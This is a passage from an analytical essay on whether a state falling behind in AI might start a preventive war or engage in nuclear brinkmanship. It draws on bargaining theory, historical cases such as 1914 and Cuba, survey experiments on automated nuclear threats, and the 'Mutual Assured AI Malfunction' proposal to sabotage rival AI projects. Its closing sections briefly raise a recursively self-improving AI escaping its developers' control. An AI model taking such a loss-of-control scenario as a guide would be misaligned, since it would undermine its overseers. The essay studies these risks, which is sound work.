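Nuclear war is well past that limit. With a cost of 0.6, fighting yields −0.1, which is worse than giving up everything in dispute without fighting. The lagging state would attack only if −0.1 were greater than 0.1 + 0.9 × *L*, where *L* is the value it places on life under its rival. *L* would have to be below about −0.22, which is lower than the value of the war itself. A leader would have to believe that the rival's dominance meant something like the destruction of the nation, or perhaps the leader's own death. A cost of 0.6 is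 probably also far too low for a large nuclear war, and the higher the true cost, the worse life under the rival would have to be for the state to attack.

A leader who would never choose a nuclear war might still take an action that risks one. Suppose a conventional strike would cost the lagging state 0.05 and carry a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war costing 2, or twice everything in dispute. The expected cost is 0.25, well under the limit of 0.4.

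In the model, each state acts as a single person, which can hide another motive for war. Powell shows that if winning a war would help a faction stay in power, it may prefer fighting to a settlement that would be better for the country. A government that expected to lose office after conceding to a rival state could have this motive.

### Uncertain shifts and hidden programmes

The model also assumes that the shift is certain and that an attack would stop it. Doubt about the shift makes war less attractive, but perhaps not by much. In the starting case, slightly more than a one-in-six chance of losing all bargaining power is enough to justify an attack. Doubt about whether the attack would work has a stronger effect. If power is due to fall by 0.3, waiting is worth 0.19. An attack that yields 0.4 if it stops the shift, and nothing if it fails, would need about a 48 per cent chance of success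 to match waiting.

These calculations take the shift in power as given, but a state has to invest in new weapons to bring it about, and its rival may not notice. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that peace prevails if the investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters it. If the investment can be hidden, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

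*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) uses the theory to explain the American invasion of 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration had less confidence that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, so it treated an unlikely danger almost as a certainty. The political scientist David Lake objects that commitment problems are always present in international politics, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq rather than North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. He thinks bias and self-delusion in Washington and Baghdad caused the war.

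Debs and Monteiro reply that the problem varies in severity. American leaders expected an easy victory over Iraq and thought that an Iraqi bomb would change a lot. North Korea could inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, and a North Korean bomb would change less because Washington already had few options there. This explains fairly well why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. But Debs and Monteiro concede that their framework cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much, and Lake's psychological account may explain that better.

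Attacking the leading state in AI would bring the attacker great harm, as attacking North Korea would, but the lagging state may fear a far greater loss of power than American leaders feared from Iraq. The theory gives no clear answer when both the harm from war and the feared loss of power are huge. Its reassuring result, that the threat of preventive war deters investment a rival can see, also applies poorly to AI. A threat to start such a war with a nuclear power over its data centres is hard to believe, so it might not deter the investment.

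*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) studies how new military technologies spread, using examples such as muskets in precolonial New Zealand and the end of the American nuclear monopoly. When one side already has the technology and the other may acquire it, war is more likely if the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and durable. When neither side has it yet, the danger is greater if one side is more likely to get it, and if both expect a war once either does. The second case is closer to a race to superintelligence. Expecting war can then help cause it, because a state that thinks it will eventually have to fight has less reason to wait.

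Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, consider a state that gets only occasional information about a rival's nuclear programme. If the two cannot reach a deal, the state normally waits and attacks only when it thinks the rival is about to get the bomb. Waiting makes sense because the programme may stall, but the rival can also get the bomb unexpectedly, or the state can start a war because it wrongly believes the bomb is close. They report that most confrontations over nuclear programmes fit this pattern.

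An observer who hears nothing about a rival's programme grows more suspicious over time. Suppose a programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of entering its final stage and, once there, a 20 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon. Under Bas and Coe's formula, an observer who hears nothing would estimate a 26 per cent chance that the programme is in its final stage after five years, and a 36 per cent chance after ten. The estimate never rises above 44 per cent, because the formula assumes that everyone would notice a finished weapon, and a programme that entered its final stage long ago would probably have produced one.

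A finished AI system might be much easier to hide. If completion could stay secret too, the chance that the same programme had at least reached its final stage would be 65 per cent after ten years and keep rising. Seeing no obvious breakthrough would then be much less reassuring.

Better monitoring may not solve this. Bas and Coe find that monitoring a nuclear programme more closely, or delaying it, can sometimes encourage proliferation. A plausible reason is that a rival expecting good warning can wait longer before attacking, which makes the programme safer to pursue.

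### How AI changes the calculation

AI could make the commitment problem worse by shifting power quickly. In Powell's theory, the danger comes from sudden shifts in power. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that AI capabilities, at least, could change quickly, even if military power changes more slowly.

The balance is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are often imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already broken into its networks.

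The most serious possibility is a lasting lead. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and thinks it more likely than not that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive advantage. No other government could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so the promises would be worth little from the start. Delaney calls the resulting war "pre-emptive", but the motive is preventive. One commenter on the essay put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because it is so hard to reliably destroy a rival's second-strike forces. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that appear gradually. If governments see it that way, few will feel an urgent need to attack.

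Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons to doubt that states would fight. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also find it hard to justify a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But such doubts would make war less likely mainly while the danger remained remote. Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

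More information can therefore either calm a lagging state or alarm it. Powell uses Britain in 1939 as an example of alarm. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims had encouraged British leaders to make concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, and war became more likely. Similarly, proof that a rival's AI was weaker than expected would help to keep the peace, but proof that it was about to make the lagging state defenceless could make war more likely.

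Catching up would reduce the incentive to attack much more. Suppose that in the starting case the lagging state would lose all its power for a short period, which has a weight of only 0.1, and then return to its original position. Waiting would still yield at least 0.42 (0.1 before the shift, nothing during the weak period and 0.32 afterwards), compared with 0.4 from fighting. The state would therefore do better to wait, even though a permanent loss of 0.07 would be enough to justify an attack.

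The lagging state currently has some reason to expect to catch up. Chinese models trail the frontier by only months, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. But waiting to catch up is unsafe if the leading state can use a brief lead to disarm its rival or occupy disputed territory, because the effects would outlast the lead. A few months would be very little time to prepare and carry out a disarming strike, but might be enough to use a cyberweapon.

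China has another reason to wait. Its nuclear arsenal is still growing, so its ability to retaliate may improve even while its AI lags. Whether waiting helps China overall depends on whether its ability to retaliate improves faster than its AI falls behind.

The long-term cost of deterrence could push a lagging state towards war even if its power was not falling. Powell notes that a state may tire of paying it and attack to remove the threat for good. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, the United States would have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". The United States never started such a war. If striking first brings no advantage and both governments care about the distant future, in Powell's model war occurs only when fighting would destroy less than the two sides together spend on arms.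 A large nuclear war would destroy far more. Even if Pimpale is right that a lagging state would have to spend heavily to protect its missiles, that expense alone would be a poor reason to fight.

An advantage to striking first would make matters worse. Fearon shows that no peaceful deal is stable if attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If the chance is 0.7 for the side that strikes first and 0.3 for the side that waits, the difference is 0.4, so no deal would be stable with combined costs of 0.2. Nuclear-scale costs of 0.6 on each side would prevent this instability, because their total of 1.2 exceeds the largest possible difference, which is 1. A credible disarming strike would weaken that protection by increasing the benefit of attacking first and reducing the expected retaliation. Fearon doubts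 that first-strike advantages often rule out every bargain. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range of possible bargains and make other disputes more dangerous.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a longer list of conditions in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms.

### Germany in 1914

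The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The First World War is the most disputed example. In 1914 Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917. The German foreign minister later said that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, had urged him that spring to consider fighting before Russia was ready.

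The German fear closely fits the theory of the commitment problem. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans and endangered the survival of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, even though it might never have invaded Germany. Russia had reason to promise not to do this, since it did not want a war while it was still arming. Fearon argues that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one.

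Dale Copeland gives the preventive motive a larger role. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that major wars typically begin when a militarily dominant state becomes convinced that its decline will be deep and unavoidable. Germany had a very strong army in 1914 but could not match Russia's population or potential for growth. In Copeland's account, German leaders wanted a major war by the end of July and manoeuvred to make Russia look like the aggressor so that the German public would support it.

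Fearon, citing the political scientist Jack Levy, objects that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. They accepted a serious risk of a wider war without necessarily wanting one. On the night of 29–30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also pressed Austria to halt its army in Belgrade and negotiate. Copeland treats this as part of the effort to blame Russia, while many historians think Bethmann was genuinely alarmed, especially by signs that Britain would fight. His messages cannot easily settle the argument, because he would have had reasons to appear conciliatory whether he wanted war or wanted to avoid it.

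Historians who spread the blame more widely object that Austria had its own reasons for attacking Serbia, and that decisions in Vienna, St Petersburg and Paris also helped turn a Balkan dispute into a European war. Timing is another problem for a purely preventive explanation, because Moltke had already called for war in December 1912, yet Germany stayed at peace through the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues more generally that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

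Germany's leaders also faced a less frightening choice than the leaders of a nuclear-armed state that was falling behind would. They could hope to win, and they did not expect to lose their cities within an hour if the war went badly. 1914 is therefore weak evidence that a state would deliberately start a nuclear war to avoid decline. It better supports Fearon's more modest conclusion that fear of Russia's growth made Germany's leaders much more willing to let a crisis become dangerous.

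## Brinkmanship: competing in willingness to risk disaster

A state can pressure a rival by creating a danger that both sides share, even when an outright threat of war would not work. Brinkmanship may especially appeal to a lagging state because success depends less on the quality of its army or AI than on how much danger its leaders will accept.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

If one person in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other has little reason to believe the threat, since the person making it would drown too. A nuclear-armed state has the same problem when it threatens a rival that can retaliate. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, imagines a European country with a modest nuclear force telling the Soviet Union to get out of Hungary or suffer terrible damage. The Soviet leaders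 would ignore the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal for the European country and nothing would oblige it to follow through.

A state that is falling behind would gain little by saying that it *might* attack. It would be admitting that it still has a choice, and its rival could guess that it would choose not to.

Schelling's answer is for the threatener to give up some control over the final decision. The person making the threat can start rocking the boat. Rocking will probably not tip it over, so someone who would never choose to drown may be willing to do it. The other person can see that the danger is real and that rowing would end it. When the only punishment is too terrible to use, a small chance of it can serve as a lesser one.

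The chance of nuclear disaster comes from things that no government fully controls. Warning systems give false alarms, officers panic or misuse their authority, and each side misreads the other. Schelling adds that even a government of calm and responsible people makes decisions imperfectly, and that what it does in an emergency may depend on who happens to be in the room or whether somebody has finished a particular study. These failures are more dangerous in a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side fears that the other will strike first.

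To isolate the principle, Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a small, known probability of setting off total war. The box's owner shows the rival that the wheel will keep spinning until the rival meets certain demands, and that nobody can stop it before then. The risk has to be small because it begins at once, before the rival has had time to comply. It also accumulates, so a risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to almost 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year.

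Governments have no such box, and just announcing that their readiness for war has risen from 2 per cent to 7 per cent would not frighten an opponent. To raise the risk, they have to do something that makes both sides less sure they can keep control. Schelling's examples include adopting a menacing military posture, sending more troops, introducing new weapons into a limited war, blockading ports and relying on headstrong allies.

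A crisis then proceeds by steps. One government makes a demand and does something that makes war a little more likely. Its rival can give way, offer a bargain or stand firm, perhaps adding a risky move of its own. If the rival stands firm, the first government must decide whether to back down, wait or go further. This continues until one side concedes rather than run more risk, the two agree on terms, or the disaster happens. Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, where nobody can tell exactly how likely the next step is to cause a fall. Getting through one crisis safely does not show that the risk was small.

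Forcing a rival to change what it is doing is also harder than preventing it from acting. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the other driver has to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants to make someone else move usually has to create the danger and keep it going until the other complies. Strategists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence. A lagging state would be practising deterrence if it warned its rival to stay out of its territory, and attempting compellence if it demanded that the rival shut down an AI project already under way.

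One objection to Schelling's theory is that, without a doomsday machine, somebody still has to decide to fire. Pauly and McDermott emphasise this choice in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022) and argue that emotions can introduce chance in ways that a cost-benefit calculation does not capture. A humiliated or terrified leader might give an order they would have thought absurd a week earlier. If so, a government's plan to raise risk in a controlled way also depends on its own leader's state of mind.

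### How much risk each side will accept

A simple formula gives the highest chance of disaster that a government would accept rather than concede, which strategists call its critical risk. Let *w* be the value of winning the dispute, *s* the value of conceding (usually negative) and *D* the loss in a disaster. Assume that if the government stands firm, its rival will give way unless disaster comes first. With a chance of disaster *r*, standing firm is worth *w* with probability 1 − *r* and −*D* with probability *r*. The government therefore stands firm when

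(1 − *r*) × *w* − *r* × *D* > *s*,

which rearranges to

*r* < (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *D*).

Suppose each state would gain 10 by winning a dispute and lose 100 in a nuclear war. The leading state would lose only 5 by conceding, because it would still be ahead afterwards. The lagging state would lose 40, because its leaders think that conceding now would leave them at their rival's mercy.

| State | Value of conceding (*s*) | Loss in disaster (*D*) | Highest acceptable risk |
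|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | −5 | 100 | 13.6% |
| Lagging state | −40 | 100 | 45% |
| Leading state with AI defences | −5 | 20 | 50% |

Without the defences, the lagging state accepts more than three times as much risk as its rival, so it could win the crisis despite being weaker. The numbers are invented, and a *D* of 100 is probably much too low for a nuclear war. If *D* were 1,000 for both states, the rival's limit would fall to about 1.5 per cent and the lagging state's to about 5 per cent, which is still more than three times as high.

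The last row shows what the leading state might gain from defences good enough to cut its losses to 20. There are strong reasons to doubt that AI could provide them, but in a crisis it matters what the leading state's leaders believe. They would accept more risk than the lagging state once they expected to lose less than 23. A lagging state that saw this coming would have a reason to press its disputes early, while its threats still frightened its rival. Defences could also make crises more dangerous, because neither side would have to give way until the risk reached 45 per cent. Without them, the leading state gives way before the risk reaches 14 per cent.

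The formula overstates the risk a state would accept by standing firm, because the rival may not give way. Suppose each government sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other will yield after the next dangerous step, and plans to concede if the other does not. The leading state, without defences, would accept a risk of only 1.6 per cent on that step, and the lagging state 7.7 per cent.

The formula also omits what the two sides know about each other. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a week, the leading state could hold out for 14 weeks under the original limits, and the lagging state for 60. If both governments knew this, the leading state would concede on the first day, since 14 weeks of danger would gain it nothing. Crises drag on because neither side knows the other's limit and both have reasons to exaggerate their own. The leading state may believe it is asking for something minor, and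 so take its rival's alarm for a bluff.

Nor can anyone look up the values. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, stresses that payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, which makes successful blackmail an art rather than a matter of logic. He lists four ways to make a costly threat more plausible:

- binding oneself irrevocably to carry it out
- putting up something that one would forfeit by backing down
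- making the victim unsure what a rational person would do
- seeming to be irrational, or actually being so

### Wrestling matches and auctions

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches. Size, strength and skill decide them, so a strong wrestler can beat a weaker one who cares much more about winning. Nuclear weapons change this because a state can destroy its rival's cities without first defeating the rival's army, so even a state that is losing on the battlefield can threaten more damage. Fearon therefore compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which governments bid by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation or by accepting limited nuclear damage. How much each side cares about winning becomes at least as important as its conventional strength.

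North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but Fearon writes that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule.

A nuclear crisis is like an auction in which both sides bid by running a risk of war. Both run that risk until one of them quits, whereas in an ordinary auction only the winner pays. The highest bidder may also win nothing, because the bidding itself can cause the war. Fearon thinks such a war becomes more likely the more intensely both governments care about the dispute, and Taiwan is one of his examples.

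If Fearon is right, AI that gives the leading state a better army doesn't necessarily make that state more willing to risk disaster. It might become more willing if AI also reduced the damage it expected to suffer, or if its leaders came to care more about the dispute.

But conventional strength probably matters more than it would in a pure auction. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) notes that the balance of military strength plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely because theorists have excluded it by assumption. Leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk, because using more force would improve their chances on the battlefield but make nuclear escalation more likely.

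*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines how a state might manage this trade-off. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening to achieve a limited success with conventional forces, but it must have an option that would work militarily without escalating further than it is prepared to accept. AI might supply more of these options. A leading state that could blind the radars around a disputed island and seize it within hours, without bombing the mainland, would run a fairly small risk. The lagging state would then have to decide whether to make the situation more dangerous. But even a limited operation carries some nuclear risk. In the model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, states may be willing to fight a conventional war over something they both want, even though it could accidentally escalate into a strategic nuclear exchange.

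### Whether the stronger side wins

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that having more or better nuclear weapons than an opponent is an advantage in a crisis. The superior state would suffer relatively less in a nuclear war (its *D* in the formula is smaller), so it can run more risk. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he tested this on 52 pairs of opposing states in nuclear crises. The state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for differences between states that enter crises and states that avoid them. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome.

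Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann are much more sceptical. In 2013 they examined 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force a change in a rival's behaviour. About 20 per cent of the threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with 32 per cent of those from other states. This doesn't prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, since the states that have them may demand more. In a later book, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) discuss in *Out of the Loop*, they concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They think that nuclear threats are rarely credible except in self-defence. In one of their cases, the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. India fought back, and Pakistan withdrew.

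The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compares nuclear-armed opponents with each other and counts successful defence as well as successful demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change, many of them against states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority might help a state outlast a nuclear-armed opponent even if it doesn't make nuclear blackmail work in general.

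Kroenig's evidence is also thinner than 52 cases would suggest, because the cases come from about 20 crises and each confrontation appears twice, once from each side. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists problems that affect all such research, including the choice of cases and selection effects. A weak state that doesn't care much about a dispute will probably stay out of a crisis, so the weak states that do enter one are likely to be unusually determined. Kroenig tries to correct for this, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that David Logan (2022) and Kyungwon Suh (2023) have since questioned his findings.

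If Kroenig is right, China would start at a disadvantage in a crisis with the United States, which has about six times as many warheads. An American AI lead would add to that disadvantage if it reduced the expected damage to American cities. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the American advantage in warheads would matter much less, but a Chinese nuclear threat meant to halt American AI development would probably fail. China's leaders might call such a threat self-defence, but it would succeed only if American leaders believed they would carry it out.

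### The Soviet gamble in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is probably the best-known case of a weaker nuclear power gambling to improve its position. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000. Moscow was more worried about the gap in long-range weapons, because it had only a few dozen missiles on Soviet territory that could reach the United States. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defence, had made this weakness public. He said that after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

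Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Putting them there was a quick and cheap way to narrow the gap. He also wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an American invasion, and historians still disagree about which motive mattered more. He did not intend to cause a crisis. He sent the missiles secretly and planned to announce them in November, when it would be too late to stop him.

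An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Two days later the American strategic bomber and missile force went to the highest level of alert short of war, and Soviet ships carrying weapons began to turn back.

The crisis then began to resemble Schelling's slope. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. The depth charges near the Soviet submarine and the other U-2's stray flight came on the same day. Neither leader had wanted these incidents. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

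The outcome fits Kroenig's argument, since the state with fewer nuclear weapons gave up most of what it had tried to gain. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional superiority around Cuba, so nuclear superiority may not have been decisive. Despite American superiority, a few dozen Soviet missiles, which might not all have survived an American attack, were enough to make Kennedy very cautious. His adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted, and gave up the American missiles in Turkey to end the crisis.

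In terms of the formula, Khrushchev lost little by conceding. The Soviet Union was no weaker after the crisis than before he sent the missiles, and it had time to build more missiles at home, which it did over the following decade. A lagging state that expected its rival's AI lead to become permanent would see no such chance to catch up, so it might hold out longer than Khrushchev did.

### Automated nuclear threats

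Schelling's roulette box was imaginary, but a government could let a computer launch nuclear weapons if a rival crossed a stated line. The Soviet Union built a partial version of such a system, called Perimeter, to ensure retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether a similar system could help a state coerce its rivals. Unless programmed otherwise, a computer would carry out a threat regardless of the consequences, so a rival might find the threat easier to believe.

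Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe their test of this idea in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. Members of the British public and Members of Parliament read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that it had. In one version, Russian forces would launch under ordinary human control, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

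In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated system put the probability of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version.

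One sentence in this experiment stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable. Its effect on people's willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in each, and did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. But support for crossing Putin's line was nine points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten members. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that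 backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters.

Making the threat explicit also had a large effect. In the first experiment, all participants first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear use, and 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, that share rose to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But explicit threats also made people more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. A lagging state that made an explicit threat might win the crisis but face a better-armed rival afterwards.

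These results are useful mainly because there is no historical case to study. They are weak evidence about what a government would do, because Members of Parliament answering a survey have no secret intelligence or advisers and face no consequences if they choose badly. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and acknowledge they were not fully consistent.

The experiments also took for granted that a state could prove its system exists, which is the hardest part. A government would be unlikely to show its rival the source code, in case the rival found a weakness. It would also be tempted to bluff, because a fake system could bring the same advantage without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a reasonable chance that the system is real might be enough to make a rival back down, especially if the threatening state was losing a war and looked desperate. That seems right for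 a rival with little at stake, but less so for one that would lose an ally by backing down.

It is also difficult to decide how much control the leader should keep. If the leader can switch the system off, the rival may gamble on that happening at the last moment. If nobody can, a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war, because an automated launch system would have no officer to question the warning. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm.

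Schelling saw one advantage in automating a threat. If the threatener's nerve no longer affects the outcome, the rival has less reason to test that nerve by prolonging a crisis. This advantage disappears if both sides automate, because then neither can back away once a line has been crossed.

Such a system needs only simple rules connected to sensors, so a lagging state could make this threat even if its AI models were years behind. But it would have good reason to fear that its rival's AI could break into the system, disable it or feed it false data. Leaders who distrusted their networks that much would probably be reluctant to connect them to nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use.

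### What brinkmanship over AI might look like

No government has yet tried nuclear brinkmanship over AI, but past crises suggest how it might begin. Suppose the lagging state learns that its rival is about to deploy an AI-run network of ocean sensors that could expose the lagging state's missile submarines. It might first send a private warning, then issue a public ultimatum with a deadline for stopping the work. The ultimatum would be public partly to make it harder for the lagging state's leaders to back down.

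The lagging state could then put its nuclear forces on alert by dispersing mobile launchers, sending more submarines to sea and fitting warheads to missiles. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so fitting them to missiles would be a striking change. An alert makes the weapons harder to destroy and also raises the risk of an accident. The rival may also suspect that the lagging state is preparing to strike.

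The lagging state might also add to the pressure by sending ships and aircraft close to its rival's forces near disputed territory, interfering with undersea cables, or jamming the rival's early-warning radar, a tactic Schelling mentioned. Each of these actions would do limited harm by itself but make a serious clash more likely.

AI could make these moves harder to control. Fearon points out that if a rival may have penetrated their networks, commanders cannot tell whether a failure is an attack or an ordinary fault. He thinks this might help keep the peace, because leaders would be less confident in complex operations. But the same uncertainty could be dangerous once a crisis has begun. If a warning radar failed during a nuclear alert, its operators might think a disarming strike had started.

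The ultimatum would also be difficult to obey. In 1962 Soviet ships could turn round within hours, and American aircraft could photograph crews taking the missiles apart. But a government ordered to stop an AI project would have to show that it was not continuing the work on other computers. If that took 12 weeks, and the risk of disaster was 1 per cent a week, the two states would face a total risk of about 11 per cent even if the leading state agreed on the first day. The lagging state could reduce the danger by standing down its forces early, but it would give up its leverage before it knew whether its rival had complied. The rival would also keep its engineers and trained models, so it could resume the work later, and the lagging state might have to repeat the threat.

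Delay would favour the leading state as well. Its negotiators could ask for clarification, propose inspections and argue about definitions while its AI kept improving. To prevent this, the lagging state would have to set a short deadline and create a greater risk each week, which would make the threat more likely to end in disaster.

A dispute over territory would suit brinkmanship better. A demand that a rival's ships stay away from an island is easy to understand, and both sides can see whether the rival is obeying it. The lagging state would also be trying to deter a move rather than reverse one. So fear of a rival's AI may be more likely to affect a crisis over somewhere like Taiwan, where it would make the lagging state's leaders willing to run greater risks. Their rival could easily misjudge how far they would go, because it would be weighing the island's value while they were thinking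 about their last chance to resist.

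## Conventional attack: on the rival's AI programme or over territory

A lagging state's leaders could also use force. They might attack its rival's AI programme to stop the rival's lead from growing, or go to war over territory while they still thought they could win. Neither plan requires nuclear weapons, but when both states have them, any attack carries some risk that one side will use them.

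### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival AI project that might allow one state to dominate the others. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Its proponents think governments will want to attack such projects, and that a shared understanding of when and how they would attack could make the temptation less dangerous.

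The trigger for an attack on a rival's AI programme is a project that looks like a bid for dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. A state that handed its research to a huge fleet of AI systems might turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence before anyone could catch up. It might also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

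A state that detected such a project would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if the work continued. It might first spy on the project and secretly interfere with the training of its models. It could go on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. After each step the rival could stop the project, and it would have reason to expect harsher measures if it did not.

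Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to attack. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

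The argument for stability rests on this vulnerability. If each state can wreck the other's project, a rush towards superintelligence will probably bring an attack instead of victory, so neither state has much reason to rush. A state that can see and interrupt its rival's work also doesn't have to fear a sudden defeat. Both might eventually accept inspections, which would give them better information than spying. To preserve the balance, Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to discuss their red lines, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival sees no limited way to stop the work.

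Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks MAIM reverses the logic of deterrence, and in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could always retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay permanently ready to strike first, even on ambiguous evidence.

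Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reply that the race itself creates the danger of early or mistaken attacks, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, since a frightened government might consider bombing a data centre even without a doctrine. But a doctrine could still make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, and if that happened, governments would have one less reason to hold back.

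### Recognising a bid for dominance

A state can enforce a red line only if it can tell when its rival has crossed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that anyone could do this for an intelligence recursion. AI systems are taking over research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which it becomes fully automated. The leading state could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Programming ability, which every AI company wants for commercial reasons, also makes a model better at AI research, and engineers can add abilities after training.

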